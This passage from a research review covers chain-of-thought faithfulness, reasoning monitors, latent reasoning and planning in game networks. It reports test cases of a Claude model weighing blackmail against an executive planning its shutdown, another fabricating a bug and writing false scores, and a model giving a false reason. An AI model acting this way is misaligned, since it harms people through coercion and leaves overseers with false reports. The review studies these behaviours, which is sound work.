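An unsure model might switch to D merely because the prompt changed. It would then have no influence to report, so the true rate may be somewhat higher than the measured one.

According to Young's review, Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They attributed a suggested answer to an expert, or arranged the examples in the prompt so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. These cues changed the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models without reasoning training probably acknowledge hints even less often, since *Are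 DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often.

In Young's newer test, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced answers. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rates also varied a lot with the kind of hint and the method of counting.

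| What the hint claims | Judge finds that the reasoning relies on it | Keyword search first, judges for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key contains this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

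The keyword search matches any phrase such as "the professor said", whereas the judge checks whether the argument depends on the professor. The large gap in that row suggests that models often mention the professor without giving his opinion as their reason.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), a study of 15 models, therefore counts only reasoning that records the decision to follow the cue:

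unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the cue × share of those whose reasoning doesn't record the decision

If 40 of 100 answers follow the cue and the decision appears in the reasoning for 30 of them, then 10% of all answers (0.40 × 0.25) follow the cue without the decision appearing in the reasoning.

A faithfulness rate depends on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, but this isn't evidence that the model improved. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

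People who see only the final reply learn much less than those who see the reasoning. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Contradictions and biases nobody planted

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from ordinary influences. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers no to both questions in a pair contradicts itself.

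In one pair of questions, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When they reversed the question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no to the reversed question in 126 of 200 attempts. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but the two rely on different standards.

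The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the contradiction was frequent and matched a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. These figures are compatible with Chen and colleagues' much worse ones because the hint test covers only answers that the hint changed, while this test covers all pairs, including the many in which no bias was strong enough to matter.

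The cause of the contradictions is also uncertain. Reversing a question may change which facts the model recalls, in which case the text might accurately report the facts behind each answer. Two findings count against this explanation. Models sometimes kept their facts for one version of a question and altered them for the other, and probes could partly detect which answer a model leaned toward before the reasoning began.

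A model's written reasoning can omit factors that influence its decisions about people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge pairs of job, loan or university applications that differed in one respect. Adding a sentence about the applicant's religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate for members of minority religions by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 loan applications. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped, even counting remarks that religion was irrelevant. In one case, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

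The debt was real and may have mattered, so the text is at least partly true, but it leaves out why the same debt counted for more in one version. Some of the flips may also be random variation unrelated to religion, in which case the 12.4% figure would overstate religion's effect.

Another way to test a stated reason is to use it to predict the model's answer to a similar question. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a second model makes this prediction after reading the first model's answer and reasoning. If debt had decided the loan, someone who read that explanation should be able to predict the same decision for another applicant with the same debt. That prediction would fail in the loan case, although no sentence in the explanation is obviously wrong.

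### Reasoning that omits the hint but still carries its effect

Before hint tests became common, Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered a model's reasoning to test whether its answer depended on that reasoning (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2% of the population. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

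Cutting the reasoning short at different points changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain why written reasoning helps. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the model probably wasn't storing useful information in its choice of words.

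The model was a 2023 chat assistant without today's reasoning training, so current models may depend on their written reasoning more or less than it did.

A hint can also change the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, a professor's opinion that the answer is D might lead a model to write only arguments for D, and those arguments might then make it choose D. To test this, a researcher can remove the hint from the prompt but keep the reasoning the model wrote with it. If the answer is still D, the hint affected the answer through the text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that unmentioned hints work partly this way. They conclude that hint tests don't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning.

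They also checked whether a hint that is missing from one text appears in others. For each question, they took *n* samples in which the model had switched to the hinted answer, of which *c* mentioned the hint, and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* samples would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − (ways to choose *k* from the *n* − *c* silent samples) / (ways to choose *k* from all *n* samples)

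If 2 of 10 samples mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention is 20% when drawing one of those samples and 1 − 56/252, or 78%, when drawing five. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90% at 16 samples, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. With hints in metadata or visual markers, drawing more samples barely raised the chance.

That is good evidence that Gemma can mention the professor, but weaker evidence that its reasoning is faithful. If each sample has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 16 samples will, but users normally read only one.

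### Words that appear before the text admits anything

All of these tests detect influence indirectly, through changes in the answer. The J-lens can detect unwritten content directly, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports results from using it in safety tests of Anthropic's models.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. These are some of the words the J-lens listed before the model had written anything.

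| What the model was reading | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | "leverage", "black" (as in blackmail), "scandal" |
| The announcement of the shutdown | "threat", "survival", "preservation" |
| The last position before its reply | "leverage", "threatening", "murder", "solution" |

In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase. Its plan then changed to inserting a fabricated bug and presenting it as a discovery. The readout showed "panic" at the comma where the plan changed and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. When Opus 4.6 edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, the readout showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values.

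*Beyond the Trace* (2026) also uses J-lens readings to look for information that the text doesn't show. In its example, two attempts at the same problem contain an identical stretch of 15 tokens, but the readings during that stretch differ, and only one attempt succeeds. The text before the stretch could differ, so the example shows that a short excerpt is not enough to judge a model's state, but it doesn't show whether the whole text would be enough.

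### An option, or a description of the scene

"Leverage" could mean that Sonnet 4.5 was weighing blackmail, or it could accurately describe the emails, since any careful reader would notice that the affair gives the assistant power over the executive. "Murder" also appeared in the readout, although the researchers report only blackmail attempts, so some of the words are probably associations. The researchers interpret the sequence as the model considering coercion, which is plausible, but the readout alone isn't enough evidence for it.

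They did remove the directions for other words, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", which indicated that the model recognized a test. The share of runs in which it wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13 in 180, or 7%.

The model therefore refrained from blackmail partly because it recognized the test, though in most of the altered runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The experiment does not show that blackmail was a candidate in the ordinary runs, because it may have become one only after the researchers removed those words.

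Two further experiments would help:

1. Give the model the same emails but ask only for a summary. If "leverage" appears just as strongly, it mostly reflects what the emails contain.
2. Weaken "leverage" and "blackmail" in the altered runs. If the 13 attempts became rarer, the representations would be contributing to the action.

Neither would be enough alone. A model has to understand that it has leverage before it can use it, so weakening the word might prevent blackmail by making the model understand less, much as removing "spider" disrupts an answer about a spider's legs.

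The fabricated bug is a better example of an option under consideration, because the model acted on it. After "fake" first appeared in the readout, the model's text went back and forth between adding the invented bug and making another honest attempt, and "fake" stayed in the readout throughout. The written reasoning eventually contained both options, but the readout gave an earlier sign of the invented bug.

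Gurnee and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 choose between outcomes with no agreed best answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then started its reply with the option it had not preferred. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout just after that option, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for it. Someone reading only the argument would therefore miss the preference the researchers had measured in the earlier comparisons. Although "BUT" signals a conflict, it doesn't show that the preferred option itself was active at that point.

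### Asking a model what else it considered

Asking the model which other options it had is an alternative, but *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives a reason to distrust the reply. In one case, the researchers inserted a thought into DeepSeek-R1's reasoning that led it to leave Einstein off a list out of resentment. Einstein had been an option, but when they asked why he was missing, the model gave a false reason, saying that the list focused on the 20th century and on later pioneers.

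Models can sometimes report on their activations, though. Lindsey, at Anthropic, developed a method in which researchers add the direction for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model detects an implanted thought. Gurnee and colleagues added single J-lens directions while Sonnet 4.5 read such a question, and the model named the concept in most trials. When they added "lightning", for instance, the model reported lightning at the relevant point in its reply but didn't write the word elsewhere. When they added only the part of a concept outside the J-space, the model rarely named the concept, even at much greater strength.

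Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, describe two objections to such experiments. The model may notice only that something is unusual, without any separate awareness of its own state. An intervention may also make it more likely to say yes to any question. To deal with the second problem, they replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice of eleven answers. They added a concept at one of ten labelled tokens in the prompt, or at none, and the model had to name the position or answer "none".

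| Model | Named the correct position | Answered "none" when nothing was added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be correct 10% of the time. Accuracy was even lower with random directions of the same strength, so the models were not just detecting a large disturbance. But the researchers had kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, and false reports were common in some versions. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama named a position in about 87% of trials where nothing had been added.

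One group of attention heads, the *gate heads*, influenced whether the models reported a change, and another group, the *router heads*, influenced which position they named. When the researchers reset the gate heads, the models tended to answer "none" even if the router heads still carried the position. A model can therefore hold the information about its activations needed to answer and still report nothing. If something similar happens with ordinary options, a model's statement "I didn't consider anything else" would be weak evidence that no other option was active.

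None of these experiments tests an option that the model generated and then rejected. An injected concept is strong, comes from outside the model and doesn't compete with other options. In the soccer example, researchers could record which sports the J-lens lists before the answer, then ask the model what else it had considered. If it named tennis and basketball, that would prove little, because it could list popular sports without having considered them. A better test would raise the activation of an unlikely sport, such as curling, but not enough to change the answer. If the model then named curling as an alternative far more often than usual, that would show that its report depends on what had been active.

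### What a monitor can still learn from the text

People who oversee models usually want to know whether a model is doing something specific, such as cheating on a test, and don't need a complete account of what influenced it. *Monitorability* is the degree to which a person or program reading the model's reasoning can detect such behavior. Reasoning that leaves out half of what influenced the model can still reveal a plan to edit the file that records its test score.

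The suite of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025 scores both kinds of mistake:

monitorability score = share of affected cases the monitor flags × share of unaffected cases it clears

A monitor that flags 80% of the first and clears 90% of the second scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

A monitor's high score is not enough to show that the reasoning helped it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. A fair test has to compare a monitor that reads the reasoning with one that doesn't.

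The best argument for reading the text is that models need it for hard tasks. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested this with a game of four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for up to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one, and a single red from button A raises its chance to:

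0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 37.5%

Longer reasoning improved the choice of which button to press by only 3.0 percentage points on average, measured against ideal play, and the final choice among the four by 10.9 points. Examples of the reasoning suggest that the models were combining the evidence in writing, where a monitor could follow it. The monitor may still miss part of the process, since the activations of GPT-OSS-20B also tracked the changing beliefs that the researchers had inferred from its choices.

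A model can favour one applicant without the written calculation that a difficult plan may require. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that, in every model tested, the model's own values shaped its answers without appearing among its stated reasons. The paper treats this as evidence against expecting models to mention by default what influences them, but not against the hope that they must write out difficult plans. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) makes a similar distinction, citing Guan and colleagues' finding that leading reasoning models are fairly monitorable but reporting that monitoring is less reliable when the influence is implicit.

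Monitors are therefore more likely to catch an option that takes several written steps to carry out than a preference that settles a close decision. That advantage may not hold for every model. Young cites work by Meek and colleagues in which monitorability varied sharply between model families.

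## Networks that follow several paths at once

When a language model reasons in writing, it must choose one word at a time. It may give "rugby" a 40% probability and "tennis" 35%, but once the software draws "rugby", that word is the only new input to the next pass. If the network could feed its activation into the next pass instead of the drawn word, one reasoning step might carry both options forward.

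### Feeding an activation back as input

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Coconut that does this. Coconut uses the network's final activation as the next input, without scoring possible tokens and drawing one. The researchers call this activation a *continuous thought* because its numbers can take any value, whereas a token has to come from a fixed vocabulary. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to writing words.

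The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in stages. It first learned from questions with written reasoning. In each later stage, they replaced one more written step with a continuous thought, starting with the first step, until no written steps were left. Training penalized errors only in the remaining text, so a thought did not have to contain the same information as the step it replaced.

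The main test, ProsQA, uses invented categories. For example, the model may be told that Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket, then asked whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The facts form a graph in which each category is a point, or node, and each "every" sentence is an arrow. The model has to find a route from Rex to one of the two answers, and "zug" is a dead end.

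Hao and colleagues tested what a thought contained by making the model return to words early and measuring the probability of each category it might name. In one problem, four categories were one step from the start. After one thought, "lempus" had the highest probability, at 33%. After two thoughts, 87% of the probability was on "rorpus", which can be reached through "grimpus" but not through "lempus", so the model had not committed to "lempus" after the first thought. The researchers compare this to *breadth-first search*, which explores everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on. They argue that delaying the choice helps because the model can judge an option more accurately when few steps remain beyond it.

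These figures are still next-word probabilities, so they don't show that the network represents each category separately. A theoretical analysis of Coconut describes what such a representation could look like.

### One vector for every node reached so far

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) designed a two-layer network that searches a graph with continuous thoughts. They use *superposition* to mean a single activation that is the sum of several options' vectors. Shanahan and colleagues used the word only to describe a chatbot's behavior in the game of twenty questions.

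Take a graph with six nodes, A to F, and five arrows: A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→D. The question is whether E or F can be reached from A. Each node has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, so the amount of each node in a sum can be read off separately. One step of the search works as follows:

1. In the first layer, attention copies the start and end node of each arrow to a marker for that arrow in the prompt.
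2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every arrow whose start node it contains, and adds the end nodes of those arrows to itself.
3. The MLP removes nodes present only in tiny amounts and makes the remaining amounts equal. The result is rescaled to length 1.

The thought after *c* steps is therefore:

thought = sum of the vectors of all nodes reachable within *c* steps / √(number of those nodes)

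| Steps | Nodes in the thought | Amount of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.577 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.447 |

The network compares the amounts of E and F in the last thought, which are 0.447 and 0, and answers E. If it wrote out its reasoning instead, it would have to choose B or C first. If it chose B, it would reach the dead end D and have to go back.

This design separates generation from selection. The thoughts collect nodes without using the two destinations in the question, and only the final step compares those destinations. Changing the question to "D or F" would change the answer but none of the thoughts.

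Zhu and colleagues proved that one set of weights can solve every such problem up to a chosen size if the vectors are long enough for the vocabulary. The number of thoughts needed is about the graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between its nodes. In the best known result for written reasoning, a network of fixed depth uses on the order of *n*² steps for *n* nodes. For a graph of 20 nodes, *n*² is 400, while the diameter is at most 19. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many steps.

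*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) extends the comparison to other calculations. In (3 + 4) × (5 + 6), neither sum depends on the other, so a large enough network that reasons in activations can calculate both at once and then multiply. This takes two steps, while a written chain takes three. Xu and Sato also prove that written reasoning, because it involves random draws, can estimate how many solutions a problem has in some cases where a process without randomness can't.

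### What the trained networks did

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them, so Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch on ProsQA problems with routes of three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them. The same network with written reasoning solved about 75%, and a 12-layer version solved 83%. Guessing would solve 50%.

The trained network resembled the design but didn't treat all nodes equally. At the fourth step, the average attention score was 0.12 for arrows from nodes the network could not yet have reached, 0.61 for arrows from the newest nodes, and 2.23 for arrows on the correct route. The network already favored one route while still collecting others, so generation and selection overlapped much more than in the design.

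The correct route may have stood out because the training examples always showed it. To test this, the researchers trained another version in which the target at each intermediate stage was a random node at the right distance from the start. This version was about as accurate and still favored the correct route, so the intermediate examples can't be the whole explanation. These results come from measuring attention and similarity, so they don't show what would happen if someone removed one route from a thought.

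*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) suggests why training might preserve several routes. It proves that, in a simplified two-layer network, the strength of the match between a thought and the arrows leaving its nodes stays bounded during training. If this strength kept growing, the network would probably concentrate on a single route too early.

### The same accuracy without the thoughts

The results of several comparison models in the original Coconut experiments make the search interpretation less convincing. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

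| Model | ProsQA | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Staged training, with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Staged training, with nothing in place of the thoughts | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Coconut without staged training | 76.1 | 14.4 |

On ProsQA, the staged training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The model with pause tokens did almost as well as Coconut, even though a pause token is the same every time and so can't carry a partial solution from one step to the next. On maths, Coconut's continuous thoughts made a clearer difference.

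Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues looked for the breadth-first pattern in these comparison models in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026). A GPT-2 model given fixed placeholders instead of fed-back activations showed the pattern just as Coconut did, so the pattern doesn't depend on feeding activations back. When they kept the continuous thoughts but mixed up the order of the training stages, the pattern reversed.

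Removing the thoughts from the trained Coconut models hardly changed accuracy on ProsQA, where the thoughts looked like a search. Accuracy went from 98.0% to 97.8%. On maths it fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, even though the thoughts there did not look like a search, since the readouts rarely contained two different intermediate results at once.

A model might use its thoughts when it has them and fall back on another method when it doesn't. To test this with activation patching, Aswal and colleagues ran Coconut on a different problem and then restored the original activations at the thought positions. On ProsQA, this recovered almost none of the original output, while restoring the prompt's activations recovered much of it. On maths, restoring all the thoughts together worked best. A hidden search in the ProsQA thoughts is therefore unlikely, at least in GPT-2.

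### Three or four paths in one reasoning chain

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, report parallel paths in larger models trained by a different method. These models' latent steps are weighted mixtures of vectors for words in their vocabulary. A Llama model with a billion parameters solved an average of 55.8% of problems on four sets of maths questions, compared with 53.8% with written reasoning, and the latent reasoning was less than a fifth as long.

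To count the paths, the researchers had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each problem in one of these sets. One problem concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. One solution is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18. Another is 16 − 4 = 12, then (12 − 3) × 2 = 18. For each latent step, the researchers added up the probability on the tokens that a given solution has at about that point. They averaged the logarithms of these sums over all the steps and converted the averages into shares *P* with a softmax. The *effective number of paths* is:

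N = exp(−sum over solutions of P × ln P)

N is 1 if one solution has the whole share and 4 if four solutions have equal shares. On average, N was between 3 and 4. The researchers treat any N above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning and say that 1.7 corresponds to a split of about 70% to 30%. But that split gives an N of 1.84, and 1.7 corresponds to a split of about 78% to 22%.

The measure can be high for reasons other than parallel reasoning:

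- Different solutions share many tokens. Both solutions to the egg problem contain 16, 3, 4, 2 and 18, so a model following only one of them also gives support to the other.
- The shares always total 100%. If the latent steps gave no probability to any of four solutions, all four would get the same minimum score and N would be 4.
- The scores are averages over the whole chain, so a model that moved from one solution to another could get the same N as one that followed both at once.

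Deng, Pang and colleagues show a value above 1.7 at every step in one example, which partly answers the last point. They did not test whether weakening one path made the answer depend more on the others. The gains in accuracy and length are real, but a model could achieve them by compressing a single path.

### Where the extra paths disappear

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for parallel paths in three settings and found clear signs of them only in small networks trained from scratch.

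The first was Soft Thinking, which needs no extra training. At each step it feeds the model an average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If "rugby" has 60% and "tennis" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the "rugby" vector plus 0.4 times the "tennis" vector. The researchers compared the activations that followed such mixtures in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with those that followed the most probable token alone. Their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

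There was often little to mix, since the average uncertainty in the mixtures was about that of a 95% to 5% split. When a mixture was uncertain, the choice was often between punctuation marks or prepositions, not between different ways of solving the problem. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) also found that Soft Thinking in its basic form generally did worse than ordinary written reasoning.

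A different problem with fine-tuned Coconut models was that they barely needed their thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2 and three newer models on ProsQA, then removed the thoughts and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. In GPT-2's readouts, the final answer ranked highest from the first step onward. With written reasoning, the next category on the route ranked highest at first, and the final answer overtook it only at the end. The Coconut model had apparently found the answer while reading the question and then repeated it in its thoughts.

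Only the networks trained from scratch gave substantial probability to both the correct next node and its wrong neighbors. Their accuracy also dropped sharply without their thoughts, from 94.5% to 13.8% for a two-layer network and from 91.2% to 34.1% for a 12-layer one. But these drops probably exaggerate how much information the thoughts carry. If the networks had lost only the search, they could still have been right half the time by picking one of the two answers at random. They had learned to output a node one step further along the route with each additional thought, so without any thoughts they may have output an early node.

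Width mattered more than depth. Of two networks with about 15 million parameters each, the one with two layers and 768 numbers at each position solved 96.0% of problems, while the one with 12 layers and 320 numbers at each position solved 72.4%. Removing the thoughts from the narrower network lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points. The advantage of width fits the theoretical design, which needs a separate direction for each node.

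These results don't directly contradict those of Deng, Pang and colleagues, because nobody ran both sets of tests on the same models. The effective number of paths compares the model's probabilities with complete solutions written by GPT-5. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured which categories the thoughts favored and what happened when the thoughts were removed. The removal test is better evidence about whether a model uses its thoughts, but a model could also depend on thoughts that follow a single path. A fair comparison would remove the tokens specific to one solution from a latent step and check whether the model still reached the right answer through another solution.

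### Why ordinary training may favor a single token

Training on next-token prediction rewards a network for turning a mixed activation into a clear preference for one word, even if the mixture would have been useful later.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this by giving Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, equal mixtures of random tokens. The readouts became much more certain in the final layers, however many tokens were in the mixture. In a copy with random weights, they stayed uncertain throughout. Across versions saved during training, the certainty grew gradually, so it comes from training and not the architecture.

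Coconut feeds back the final activation, which comes after these layers and may have lost much of the information about the less likely options. Middle layers can still hold several options, so this result is compatible with Shalev and colleagues' sets of intermediate answers and with the unused paths that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues detected.

Training on written reasoning doesn't always prevent superposition. When the researchers trained a small network to solve ProsQA in writing and then with continuous thoughts, it still assigned probability to wrong neighbors as well as the correct next node. The amount and variety of text may matter, or a large pretrained model may learn a shortcut that a small new one can't.

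### Proposing, evaluating and searching in Go

Game-playing programs have long explored several options, but usually with separate components for each part of the job. AlphaGo, the Go program that Silver, Huang and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), had a *policy network*, which gives each legal move a probability, and a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a position. A search program used both to explore possible continuations. Slightly simplified, it chose which move to explore next by comparing:

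score = average value found so far + c × policy probability / (1 + number of times explored)

Suppose c is 1. The policy network gives move X a probability of 60%, and the search has explored it five times with an average value of 0.40. Its score is 0.40 + 0.60/6 = 0.50. Move Y has a probability of only 10%, but the search has explored it once and found a value of 0.55, so its score is 0.55 + 0.10/2 = 0.60. The search explores Y next, although the policy network gave X a higher probability.

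AlphaGo meets all three criteria for separating generation from selection. Its policy and value networks learned different things, programmers could replace one without changing the other, and each could fail on its own. If the policy network gives a winning move almost no probability, the search may never examine it properly. Even if the search does examine the move, it may reject it because the value network misjudges it.

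Inside a single network, no such boundary is built in, and it isn't obvious that the network looks ahead at all.

### Looking ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that also combines a network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied its policy network without the search, so the network had to choose a move in one forward pass. It has an activation for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each token.

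The researchers used tactical puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves. Suppose a player gives up a knight on one square so that the queen can give checkmate on a different square two moves later. If the network's choice of the knight move depends on the later checkmate, the activation at the second square should affect that choice. Activation patching showed that the squares where future moves end had unusually large effects. Blocking a single attention link between the relevant squares also made the correct first move much less likely. A probe predicted the player's move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

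Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles to favor look-ahead, so their results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary positions. They also tested only one line of play at a time. They did not examine whether the network compares that line with others, so they had no evidence about rejected plans.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to longer and alternative lines. It found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and it found evidence that the network considered several sequences of moves. How the network looked ahead depended strongly on the position. The network must represent a second line to compare it with the first, but it could also respond to both without working out which is better.

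Sometimes the network finds the right move and then drops it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move is the favorite in a middle layer but not in the final output. Either the look-ahead failed, or it worked and something else overruled it. To find out, the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' interventions on these puzzles. They measured the correct move's log-odds, which can reveal changes in even a small probability:

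log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A fall from 4% to 1% lowers the log-odds by 1.4, about as much as a fall from 80% to 50%. If the look-ahead still supported the correct move, disrupting the look-ahead should lower the move's remaining probability further. The paper concludes that the look-ahead still works, but that general preferences the network learned in training override it. This is close to a separate failure of selection, because the network had a good candidate available and output another. The case would be clearer if weakening the general preference alone restored the correct move.

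### Rejected plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a network that learned to play it by trial and error, without a search program or a description of how moves change the board. The network runs its layers several times before each move and keeps its activations from one move to the next, which gives it more time to develop a plan than the chess network has.

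Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. Together, the predictions formed a map of the intended routes. When the researchers added the probes' vectors to the network's activations to represent a different route, the network often followed it, even if it was longer. The plans therefore affected the network's moves.

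The maps also showed several routes growing at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, an early route for a box turned out to be unworkable, and another replaced it before the network acted. These replacements are some of the most direct evidence that a network can generate a plan and then reject it. But they are individual cases, and a probe could show one route replacing another even if the network had only become more certain about the board.

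Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar plans in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*. Their probes predicted future moves, and changing the activations along the probes' directions changed what the network did. The network sometimes walked in circles in difficult positions before making progress. Letting it run extra passes without moving helped it solve more levels, so it was probably using the detours to continue planning.

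In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism. The network stores its plans in sets of activations that each stand for one direction. A high value at a square means a box there will be pushed in that direction. The network's weights lengthen the route by extending these values from square to square. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can develop.

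This explains how the network can reject a plan without a separate evaluator like AlphaGo's. The same activations encode where a route goes and how strongly the network favors it, and obstacles weaken a route the network has already proposed. Generation and selection use partly different information, but they share one representation and happen together over several passes.

These experiments don't show whether language models do something similar. Jenner and colleagues note that chess may favor look-ahead unusually strongly, and Sokoban probably does too. In both games, a researcher can also draw a candidate plan on a board and check whether it leads to a legal solution. Nobody has an equally clear way to lay out the alternatives a language model might consider when it answers an open-ended question.

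## Sampling many answers and picking one

A Sokoban network proposes and rejects routes in the same activations, so the two steps are hard to separate. A much simpler system built around a language model keeps them separate. Software runs the model on one question many times, producing readable answers that differ because each token is sampled at random. Once these candidates are finished, a *selector* picks one. The selector may be a program that finds the most common answer, a second network trained to score answers, or the same model instructed to check them.

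### How often a correct answer is among the samples

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If every attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. The chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.98^64, or 27%, so the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@64) is 73%. But a randomly chosen answer is still correct only 2% of the time, because on average 1.28 of the 64 are correct. A perfect selector would raise the success rate to 73% without any change to the model.

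Two models with the same average success rate per attempt can have very different pass@k. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@64 of 73%. A model that always solves 2 problems out of 100 and never solves the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass@64 is only 2%.

### Voting for the most common answer

The simplest way to pick an answer is a majority vote. The software samples several solutions, groups them by final answer, and returns the answer from the largest group. If a model reaches the correct answer in 30% of its attempts and no wrong answer in more than 10%, a vote over many samples will almost always be right. If the correct answer appears in 2% of attempts and one wrong answer in 20%, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return a wrong answer.

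Voting selects the answer the model generates most often, without evaluating any of the answers, so it can't correct the error when the most frequent answer is wrong.

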